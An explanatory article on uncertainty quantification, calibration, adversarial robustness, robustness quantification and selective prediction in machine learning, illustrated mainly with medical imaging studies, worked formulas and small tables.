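# Uncertainty quantification as a safety property: how reliability and robustness research overlap in machine learning

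## What uncertainty, robustness and safety mean here

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning means estimating, for each prediction, how likely it is to be wrong or how widely the true answer may vary. Engineers want these estimates because, if a model's confidence drops when its answer is likely to be wrong, a person can check the answer or the system can withhold it before the error does harm. Robustness research is concerned with a different problem, that a model that performs well on ordinary inputs may fail on unusual ones or on inputs designed to break it. The two fields share many methods and terms, but they test models in quite different ways.

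*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently to refer the patient. On 997 new patients, it made the wrong recommendation 5.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight human experts working from the same scans. The team then collected scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine, which produces visibly different images. Engineers can adapt the system to a new machine by retraining the first stage, which maps the tissue, while keeping the second stage, which makes the diagnosis. The team reported that referral accuracy stayed about the same after this retraining.

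The remedy works because somebody knew that the machine had changed. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2024) observe that engineers can manage a change fairly easily when they anticipate it, but that mostly they cannot. A missed change can greatly reduce a model's performance. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested a classifier that grades how abnormal the cells on a tissue slide look. When the slides came from a different scanner, its F1 score (a number from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe abnormality. A pathologist looking at one slide sees only the classifier's answer, not this decline. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT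 segmentation* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, calls a failure silent when the model's confidence stays high while its accuracy drops.

### From a score to a safe outcome

Suppose the hospital installs the new scanner without retraining the model. For the model's uncertainty to protect a patient, its uncertainty score must rise on the scans it misreads, and the hospital must have set a threshold that those scores cross. Crossing the threshold must make the system abstain, defer to a specialist or, in a vehicle, slow down. This must lead to a fallback that is safer than the model's answer, such as review by a specialist who has time to look. Uncertainty is a safety property only if all four conditions hold.

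The losses at each step compound. If the threshold catches 90% of the model's errors, 90% of those scans reach a specialist in time, and the specialist corrects 90% of the errors in them, then about 27 errors in 100 still affect the patient.

Research on medical images has found weak points throughout the process of using uncertainty scores to flag errors for review. Sometimes an error gets no score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) describes a system that outlines organs on scans and computes uncertainty inside each outline. If the network misses an organ entirely, there is no outline to score, so the system doesn't flag the error for a reviewer. These missed organs are arguably the most important errors to catch.

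The threshold can fail even when the score works well. A cut-off that sends 5% of scans to a specialist on the old machine might send half of them on the new one, or none. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, warns against assuming that a single threshold carries over between settings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls for detectors with few false alarms, because operators who receive constant warnings stop heeding them. The number of errors caught also depends on the rule that turns scores into decisions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) found that the best pairing of score and rule removed about 80% of the errors in outlining retinal vessels while deferring a quarter of the pixels. With the same model and images, a bad pairing removed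 less than a third as many. These results come from one preprint on one kind of image, and Maganti concedes that scattered deferred pixels may be impractical for a human to review.

In some systems, the uncertainty score directly determines what the system does. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) describes a magnetic resonance scanner that shortens the examination by stopping as soon as the uncertainty about the result is low enough. The raw uncertainty estimates were systematically overconfident, so the scanner stopped while the error was still high. Widening the estimates with conformal prediction, a statistical correction based on held-out data, made its stopping decisions safer.

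The fallback, meaning what happens when a model is too uncertain to rely on, gets the least attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that asking a human is the natural response to an unfamiliar input, but that there may be no time to ask in an emergency, and it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that withholding the least certain predictions made the remaining ones more reliable under changed imaging conditions. It leaves the question of what doctors do with the withheld cases to future work, so it does not show whether patients benefit.

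### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. Take 1,000 scans on which a model gives its answer with 80% confidence:

- If 800 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level.
- If 600 are right, it is overconfident there by 20 percentage points.

To get one number for a whole model, researchers commonly sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

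$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Calibrated numbers are useful because people act on them. As Rudner and Toner point out, a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a classifier would label both as healthy.

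Good calibration does not guarantee that a confidence threshold will separate wrong predictions from right ones. A model that is right on 80% of scans and assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which scans to hand over. A second model with the same accuracy might assign 99% confidence to every scan it gets right and 98% to every scan it gets wrong. It is poorly calibrated, yet a threshold at 98.5% catches every error. This model has a good uncertainty ranking, meaning that its uncertainty score is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, whatever the numerical values. Maganti observed this difference between calibration and ranking in practice when a standard recalibration method did not improve deferral.

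Both properties also describe a model on a particular population of inputs. A model that is well calibrated on the old scanner may not be on the new one, and many studies never check. *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier*, on narrowing of the spinal canal, lists as a critical limitation that it evaluated uncertainty only on data similar to the training data.

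### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information in the task, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) illustrates the difference with roulette. A player who knows how a wheel behaves still cannot predict the next spin, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A player who has to choose among several wheels without knowing how any of them behaves also has epistemic uncertainty. In the eye clinic, a scan too blurred to show where one tissue ends adds aleatoric uncertainty, while a scan from an unfamiliar machine adds epistemic uncertainty.

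A common way to separate them uses an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, measures in bits how spread out its probabilities are: 0 if one answer has all the probability, 1 for an even split between two answers. Let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the predictions of the $M$ members and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

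The disagreement term $I$, also known as mutual information, is whatever remains after subtracting the average member entropy from the total. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. Researchers usually read the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. With two models and the answers "diseased" and "healthy", the sums come out like this:

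| First model | Second model | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The total does not distinguish the first two ensembles, although they call for different responses. When both models predict 50/50, the scan itself may be ambiguous, so a sharper scan might help and more training probably would not. Near-certain but contradictory predictions suggest that the training data did not determine which answer is correct.

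Disagreement can work very well as a warning. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, disagreement was measured across repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off, and its average over a scan separated familiar from unfamiliar scans with no overlap. But if both models are 99% sure and both are wrong, as could happen in the last row of the table, every term is close to zero and no threshold on any of them will help. Rudner and Toner raise this possibility for ensembles in general, and add that nobody can verify in advance that it will not happen on a given input.

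Researchers also interpret the two terms more loosely than the algebra suggests. De Fauw and colleagues trained several copies of their tissue-mapping network so that differences between the copies would reveal regions where the image does not determine the tissue. They were using disagreement to find what the definitions above count as aleatoric uncertainty. Manchingal cites recent work that casts doubt on whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in large models.

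### Failures that happen and failures that someone looks for

The new scanner is an example of distribution shift, an unintended difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, to cause a wrong output. These limits are part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. An attacker may know every weight of the network, or may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Changes are usually limited by a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, so that the attacker may replace an input $x$ with any $x'$ for which $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$. If the norm is the largest change to any single pixel, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which a person would hardly notice. Hendrycks and colleagues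 caution against relying too heavily on this one simplification, since a malware writer has no reason to keep a program similar to a harmless one as long as it gets past the detector.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. A better attack can only lower this figure, so a fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

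Reliability researchers ask how often a model fails on the inputs that nature supplies. Robustness researchers ask whether anyone can find an input on which it fails. For a classifier $f$ and inputs $x$ with true answers $y$, the two quantities are

$$\Pr\bigl[f(x)\neq y\bigr]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\bigl[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\bigr].$$

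The error rate under random changes can be close to zero even when the error rate under worst-case changes is 100%. Suppose that around every scan, one in a million of the permitted changes flips the diagnosis. A reliability test that applies permitted changes at random would find an error rate of 0.0001%. An attacker able to search for the bad changes would find one for every scan, so robust accuracy would be zero.

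The same gap exists for uncertainty scores. A score that exposes 95% of natural errors is useful, and the harm is limited to the 5% it misses. But an attacker who knows about the threshold looks for an input that is misclassified and also scores as confident, and needs only one such input per scan.

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that takes actions in an environment and learns from a reward, a number it receives after each step. Its policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Safety research often adds a cost, a second number that measures harm, and requires its expected total to stay below a limit. Learning is itself risky because the agent has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that may fly into the ground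 while exploring.

Worst-case reasoning also applies when there is no attacker. A designer unsure how the environment will respond can collect the plausible models of it into an uncertainty set and look for a policy that performs acceptably under every one. In the mathematics, the worst-case model takes the attacker's place. The resulting policy is more cautious because it guards against every model in the set, even though all but one may be wrong.

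### Where safety agendas put these problems

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as harmful results that a system's designers did not intend. Their five problems include safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. A model that is robust to distributional shift, in their account, should often perform well on new data and should recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. One of their examples is a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for inspection. Another is an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly and confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity. They mention attackers only under "Security", in a list of related topics.

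Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped these problems differently, putting both attacks and rare natural events under robustness. They placed calibration under monitoring, alongside anomaly detection, because in their scheme human operators use it to decide when to override a model. They also suggested that training against worst-case attacks might help with rare accidents, and that models might learn to assign low confidence to adversarial inputs.

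CSET covered robustness and adversarial examples in one brief and uncertainty in another. In the uncertainty brief, Rudner and Toner judge that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates succeed in most settings, but that this can't be mathematically guaranteed without unrealistic assumptions. They advise designers to plan for cases where a model displays high confidence but is wrong because nobody thought to train or test it on that kind of situation.

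## How a model estimates its uncertainty, and how much error a prediction can withstand

A neural network that classifies inputs already produces a number that looks like a confidence. Its last layer computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The model's confidence is the largest $p_k$. At the usual temperature, $T = 1$, large networks tend to be overconfident, because training keeps pushing the probability of the correct answer towards 1 even after the network classifies the training data correctly. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommended temperature scaling, which leaves the network unchanged and picks the $T$ that gives the correct answers on held-out data the highest probability. With logits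 of 3 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82% without changing the predicted answer.

Temperature scaling can repair calibration, but it does little to change how inputs rank by uncertainty. With two possible answers, dividing the logits by $T$ never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With more answers it can reorder some inputs, although *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the ranking as unchanged. A hospital that defers the least confident 5% of scans would defer much the same scans before and after scaling.

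### Why confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) shows that when an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In almost every direction, the gap between the top logit and the others then grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the confidence approaches 100%, whatever the input depicts. For example, with two classes and a logit gap equal to $\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=10$. With a higher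 softmax temperature, the confidence still approaches 100%, but it reaches any given level at a larger $\alpha$.

Pixels have a limited brightness range, so no image can be infinitely far from the training images, and the theorem can't be used to calculate a network's confidence on a scan from a new machine. It does show that softmax confidence need not fall as inputs become less like the training data. To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, and on versions of those images with the small changes that raise confidence most. This technique is similar to adversarial training.

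### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random starting point. *Don't Collapse Your Features* used five, averaged their softmax outputs, and used the sum of the variances across members as the uncertainty score. On familiar inputs, the training data force the members towards the same answers. On unfamiliar inputs, the random starting point has more influence, so the members tend to disagree.

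An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network. Its members also share training data and architecture, so they can make the same mistakes. Averaging their predictions lowers confidence where they disagree, which helps if each member is overconfident but can make the ensemble underconfident if each is already calibrated. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, cite conflicting earlier findings on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members.

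Bayesian networks start from a probability distribution over the weights $w$. The designer chooses a prior, the data $\mathcal D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$, and the prediction averages over every setting of the weights:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p(y\mid x,w_m).$$

Nobody can compute this integral for millions of weights, so the practical question is where the samples $w_m$ come from.

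Monte Carlo dropout is the least computationally demanding way to get multiple predictions to compare. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on at prediction time, so that each run of one network counts as an approximate sample. The radiotherapy study in which disagreement separated familiar from unfamiliar scans used this method. But the designer chooses how many units to switch off, and that choice partly determines how much the runs disagree. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that the method underestimates epistemic uncertainty in practice and that researchers now generally prefer ensembles for calibration.

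Variational inference replaces the posterior $p$ with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts $q$ to minimise the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. This divergence increases sharply when $q$ covers weights that are improbable under the posterior, but only slightly when $q$ omits probable ones. So $q$ tends to settle around one solution and be too narrow.

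Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the reference method, but it requires heavy computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings, gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the true posterior in the long run. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on hundreds of specialised processors. The resulting networks beat deep ensembles on familiar data but did surprisingly badly under distribution shift. Approximating the posterior more faithfully apparently does not guarantee better behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps because the posterior's quality depends on the prior and on the assumption that new data resemble the old.

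The uncertainty values from these methods are hard to compare, partly because researchers tend to use mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles, as Manchingal notes. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) measured epistemic uncertainty on three tabular datasets with distribution shift. It used deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. Each method gave the highest value on a different dataset. A threshold tuned for one method is therefore unlikely to suit another.

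### Evidential networks

An evidential network aims to produce both a prediction and its epistemic uncertainty in a single run, which *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts with the several runs that ensembles and dropout need. Instead of one set of probabilities for the $K$ answers, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all such sets. In the common form the network computes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each answer and sets $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. The mean prediction and the total evidence are

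$$\hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k .$$

The total $S$ includes a starting value of one unit for each answer. With two answers, $\alpha=(2,2)$ and $\alpha=(200,200)$ both predict 50/50, but the first has $S=4$ and a standard deviation of 0.22 for each probability, while the second has $S=400$ and a standard deviation of 0.025. The first output is meant to represent ignorance, and the second a well-supported belief that both answers are equally likely.

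Teaching the network which of these to output is difficult. Ordinary probabilities can be learned with strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses whose average is lowest only at the true probability. If 70% of scans of a certain kind show disease, a model minimises its average log loss by predicting 70%, so it can learn the probability from labels alone. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) argues that no comparable loss exists for distributions over probabilities.

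The example above shows why the two obvious losses fail. Suppose the labels split evenly. If the loss is the average log loss over the Dirichlet distribution, $\alpha=(2,2)$ gives 0.83 and $\alpha=(200,200)$ gives 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it pushes the evidence up whether the training data contain four such inputs or four thousand. If the loss uses only the mean prediction, both give 0.69 and training doesn't push the evidence either way. Designers usually add a penalty that pulls the evidence down, but then the strength of the penalty partly determines how uncertain the network appears. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a related result that evidential models with different epistemic uncertainty can reach identical losses. The numerical value of the uncertainty score has no firm interpretation as an amount of ignorance. The score may still rank inputs usefully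 in a given application, but this has to be checked by experiment.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the predicted probabilities and measures how far an input lies from the training data. Pixels are a poor basis for this, so the detector uses the network's features $h(x)$, the numbers that an inner layer computes. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c),$$

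where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. Dividing by the covariance makes a given displacement count for more in directions where the training data vary little. *Don't Collapse Your Features* found that a version using several layers detected unfamiliar inputs best, and that a training method which pulls each class's features towards a common centre made detection worse.

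Distance measures how unlike the training data an input is, which is different from how confident the model should be in its prediction. A model may correctly diagnose a scan from a new machine that lies far from the training data, and misdiagnose an ambiguous scan from the old machine that lies close to it. The method also fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found something like this in networks trained on satellite images. When simulated cloud or other damage degraded the images, these networks' features shifted less than those of networks trained on everyday photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A distance computed from such features would presumably miss much of the damage.

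### How the estimates hold up under shift

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for later work with their comparison of uncertainty methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained models on clean data, then tested them on rotated and shifted digits, on photographs with increasingly severe corruptions, and on text and advertising data. The methods included plain softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data but fell behind under shift, while ensembles did best overall, often with only about five members. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) overstates the study's findings when it says that ensembles retain their calibration, since they also lost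 calibration, though more slowly than the other methods.

Simulated corruptions may not resemble the changes in data that occur after deployment. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 models and compared five training methods with ten methods of correcting the probabilities afterwards. Ensembles again improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, as did starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data. Correction methods designed for shift did not necessarily outperform simpler ones.

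The most useful technique for a single network was adding a few pictures unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data. This made the network's probabilities more reliable under shift. For ensembles, it worsened the trade-off between familiar and shifted data, and calibrating each member before averaging worked better. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so the right choice depends on how much shift to expect, which designers usually don't know.

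In 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images. Half of the networks had been trained on such images. They kept each network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of its features. On two datasets of colour images, expected calibration error on clean images was almost the same for the satellite-trained networks (0.023) and the general-purpose ones (0.024). At the third level of simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite-trained networks and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. Results on clean images did little to predict which network would do best on heavily degraded ones.

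The standard corrections did not help much. Temperature scaling could not restore calibration on shifted images. A Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a confidence threshold would have accepted nearly every prediction. Ensembling also failed, but it combined five small classifiers on top of the same frozen network, so all five received the same damaged features. This is a much weaker test of ensembling than Roschewitz and colleagues ran with whole networks, so the two results don't really conflict.

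### How wrong the model could be before its answer changes

Epistemic uncertainty depends on how far the learned model is from the data it will be used on, which nobody can measure without labelled examples from the new setting. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) proposed instead to measure how wrong the model could be before a particular prediction changes, regardless of how wrong it actually is.

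It applies to generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability $p(c,f)$ of a class $c$ and a set of features $f$. Most neural classifiers learn only the probability of the class given the features. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the learned distribution is wrong and could be anything at all, so that the true distribution is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,q$$

for some unknown distribution $q$. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some $q$ overturns it. These candidate distributions form an uncertainty set, and the reasoning is worst-case, as in adversarial robustness, but the perturbation applies to the model and leaves the input alone.

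The worst $q$ puts all its probability on the runner-up class together with the observed features. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest joint probabilities for those features, the prediction ceases to be safe when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_2+\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_1 .$$

Writing $D=p_1-p_2$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness

$$r=\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

Consider two patients, each with two possible diagnoses:

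| | Joint probabilities | Confidence | $D$ | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | 0.30 and 0.10 | 75% | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Rare features | 0.003 and 0.001 | 75% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Robustness distinguishes these patients even though softmax-style confidence does not, because $D$ equals the gap in confidence multiplied by the probability of the features. Under the model, 40% of patients resemble the first and only 0.4% resemble the second, so a small error in what the model learned could reverse the second diagnosis. Like distance-based detection, the measure therefore takes into account how unusual a patient's features are.

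If the true distribution lies within the permitted error, the prediction matches that of an ideal classifier which knows the true distribution. Even the ideal classifier is sometimes wrong, because aleatoric uncertainty remains. A robustness of 0.167 guarantees nothing if the model's error is larger than that. In practice, the researchers use robustness to rank predictions, expecting more robust ones to be right more often.

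This version, known as global robustness, is harsh on inputs with many features, because any exact combination of many features is improbable. Local robustness instead perturbs each part of the model separately while keeping its structure. In a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent once the class is known, the parts are the class probabilities and the probabilities of each feature within a class. The local robustness is the $\varepsilon$ that solves

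$$\max_{c\neq\hat c}\,\bigl(p(c)+t\bigr)\prod_i\bigl(p(f_i\mid c)+t\bigr)=p(\hat c,f),\qquad t=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted class. Suppose the rare patient's joint probabilities come from two equally likely diagnoses and three features, each with probability of about 0.18 under the favoured diagnosis and 0.13 under the other. The local robustness is then about 0.048, more than twenty times the global value.

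### Tests of robustness quantification

Detavernier and De Bock first tested both measures on artificial data, where they could control the shift and limit the training set to 25, 50 or 100 examples. The uncertainty scores got worse as the training data shrank and the shift grew. The robustness scores held up better, dropping considerably only in the most extreme setting.

The larger test came in Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, with 14 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables of data. They sorted each classifier's predictions from least to most reliable according to a score, rejected them in that order, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. A good score removes the errors first and so raises the average. They compared global and local robustness with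 six uncertainty measures, including maximum probability, entropy and the disagreement among ten retrained models. The results varied a lot:

| Dataset and classifier | Best uncertainty measure | Global robustness | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance in mathematics, generative forest | 0.9375 | 0.9317 | 0.9620 |
| Solar flares (small), generative forest | 0.8756 | 0.8624 | 0.9051 |
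| Adult, naive Bayes | 0.9196 | 0.7466 | 0.8891 |
| SPECT heart scans, naive Bayes | 0.9505 | 0.5738 | 0.8915 |

Local robustness came first on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests, which are relatives of the random forest that learn joint probabilities. When the researchers cut the training set to 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of its feature values, local robustness came first on 9 datasets with naive Bayes. In the standard setting with naive Bayes, the best single uncertainty measure came first on only 3 datasets, but some uncertainty measure came first on each of the 8 where local robustness did not. Local robustness therefore looks like a good default but not a replacement for uncertainty measures. Global robustness did poorly on its own.

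The researchers also combined the two kinds of score by ranking the predictions by each and taking a weighted average of the two ranks, with the weight learned from the training data. With naive Bayes, combining global robustness with an uncertainty measure beat both scores on 8 of the 14 datasets, though seven of these gains were under one percentage point. Combining local robustness with an uncertainty measure beat both on only four datasets with naive Bayes and two with generative forests. The paper reports that the combination wins in most cases, but that count includes ties in which the learned weight gave one of the scores no weight. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) had earlier found no clear winner between the two approaches and similarly modest gains from combining them.

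*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), the newest test, replaced contamination with other ways of perturbing the model and used 11 datasets. With generative forests, the best robustness measure averaged 0.880 and the best uncertainty measure 0.877. The researchers decline to name a best measure based on such small differences. They instead stress that robustness has a practical advantage, because it does not require retraining the classifier several times, as the strongest uncertainty measures do.

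All these experiments used small classifiers and features with a limited number of values, and the researchers removed continuous columns from the 14 UCI datasets. They name image classification as a promising next step because shift is so common there. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, have since lifted part of the restriction with a measure that works for any classifier that outputs probabilities, and for continuous features. It limits how far the odds between any two events may change, and the resulting robustness is

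$$r=\frac{p(\hat y_1\mid x)-p(\hat y_2\mid x)}{p(\hat y_1\mid x)},$$

where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the two most probable answers. On 15 datasets, many of them with continuous features, it helped to separate reliable from unreliable predictions.

The drawback of this wider reach is that the formula no longer depends on how rare a patient's features are, so both patients in the constructed example now get a robustness of 0.667. When there are only two possible answers, the formula ranks predictions in the same order as ordinary confidence. If a ReLU network made a prediction with confidence near 1 on an input far from its training data, that prediction would also get a robustness close to 1. Lassance and De Bock warn that their measure may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the model first.

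## Selective prediction: answering only when confident

Selective prediction means letting a model abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957, and in 1970 he worked out how to set the threshold when the penalties for errors and abstentions are known.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. If the most probable answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when

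$$1-p\le c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge 1-c .$$

With $c=0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. If a scan's top probability is 0.9, answering has an expected cost of 0.1, so the model should answer. If it is 0.7, answering has an expected cost of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 cost of abstaining, so the model should abstain. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital 50 times as much as a specialist's review, then $c=0.02$ and the threshold is 0.98.

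The rule is optimal if $p$ is the true probability, but a trained model can only estimate it. The cost $c$ is also hard to set, as Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in their survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to assign a cost to either a mistake or a handover.

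Many researchers therefore replace the costs with a constraint. They either set the error rate they will tolerate and have the model answer as many inputs as possible, or set the share of inputs it must answer and make the error rate as low as possible. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a bank that assesses loan applications. The bank sets the share if it has a fixed number of staff to review difficult cases, and the error rate if it wants to know how many staff it needs.

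### Coverage, risk and a worked example

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $g(x)$ is the confidence score and $\tau$ the threshold, then on $N$ test inputs

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\#\{g(x_i)\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\#\{g(x_i)\ge\tau \text{ and the answer is wrong}\}}{\#\{g(x_i)\ge\tau\}} .$$

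Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and a plot of selective risk against coverage is called the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, sorted from most to least confident, with errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10. A second model makes the same predictions and ranks them in the same order, except that it is most confident in the one the first model ranked last. Its errors are at ranks 1, 4 and 9.

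| | Errors at 3, 8, 10 | Errors at 1, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full coverage | 30% | 30% |
| Selective risk at half coverage | 20% | 40% |
| AURC | 0.187 | 0.424 |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The two models are equally accurate when they answer everything, but abstaining on the less confident half of inputs raises the first model's accuracy on the rest and lowers the second's. Overall accuracy alone is therefore not enough to certify a system that abstains.

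The last two rows of the table summarise the whole curve. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, here the ten levels from 10% to 100%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. They propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages accepted errors as a fraction of all inputs, including the rejected ones.

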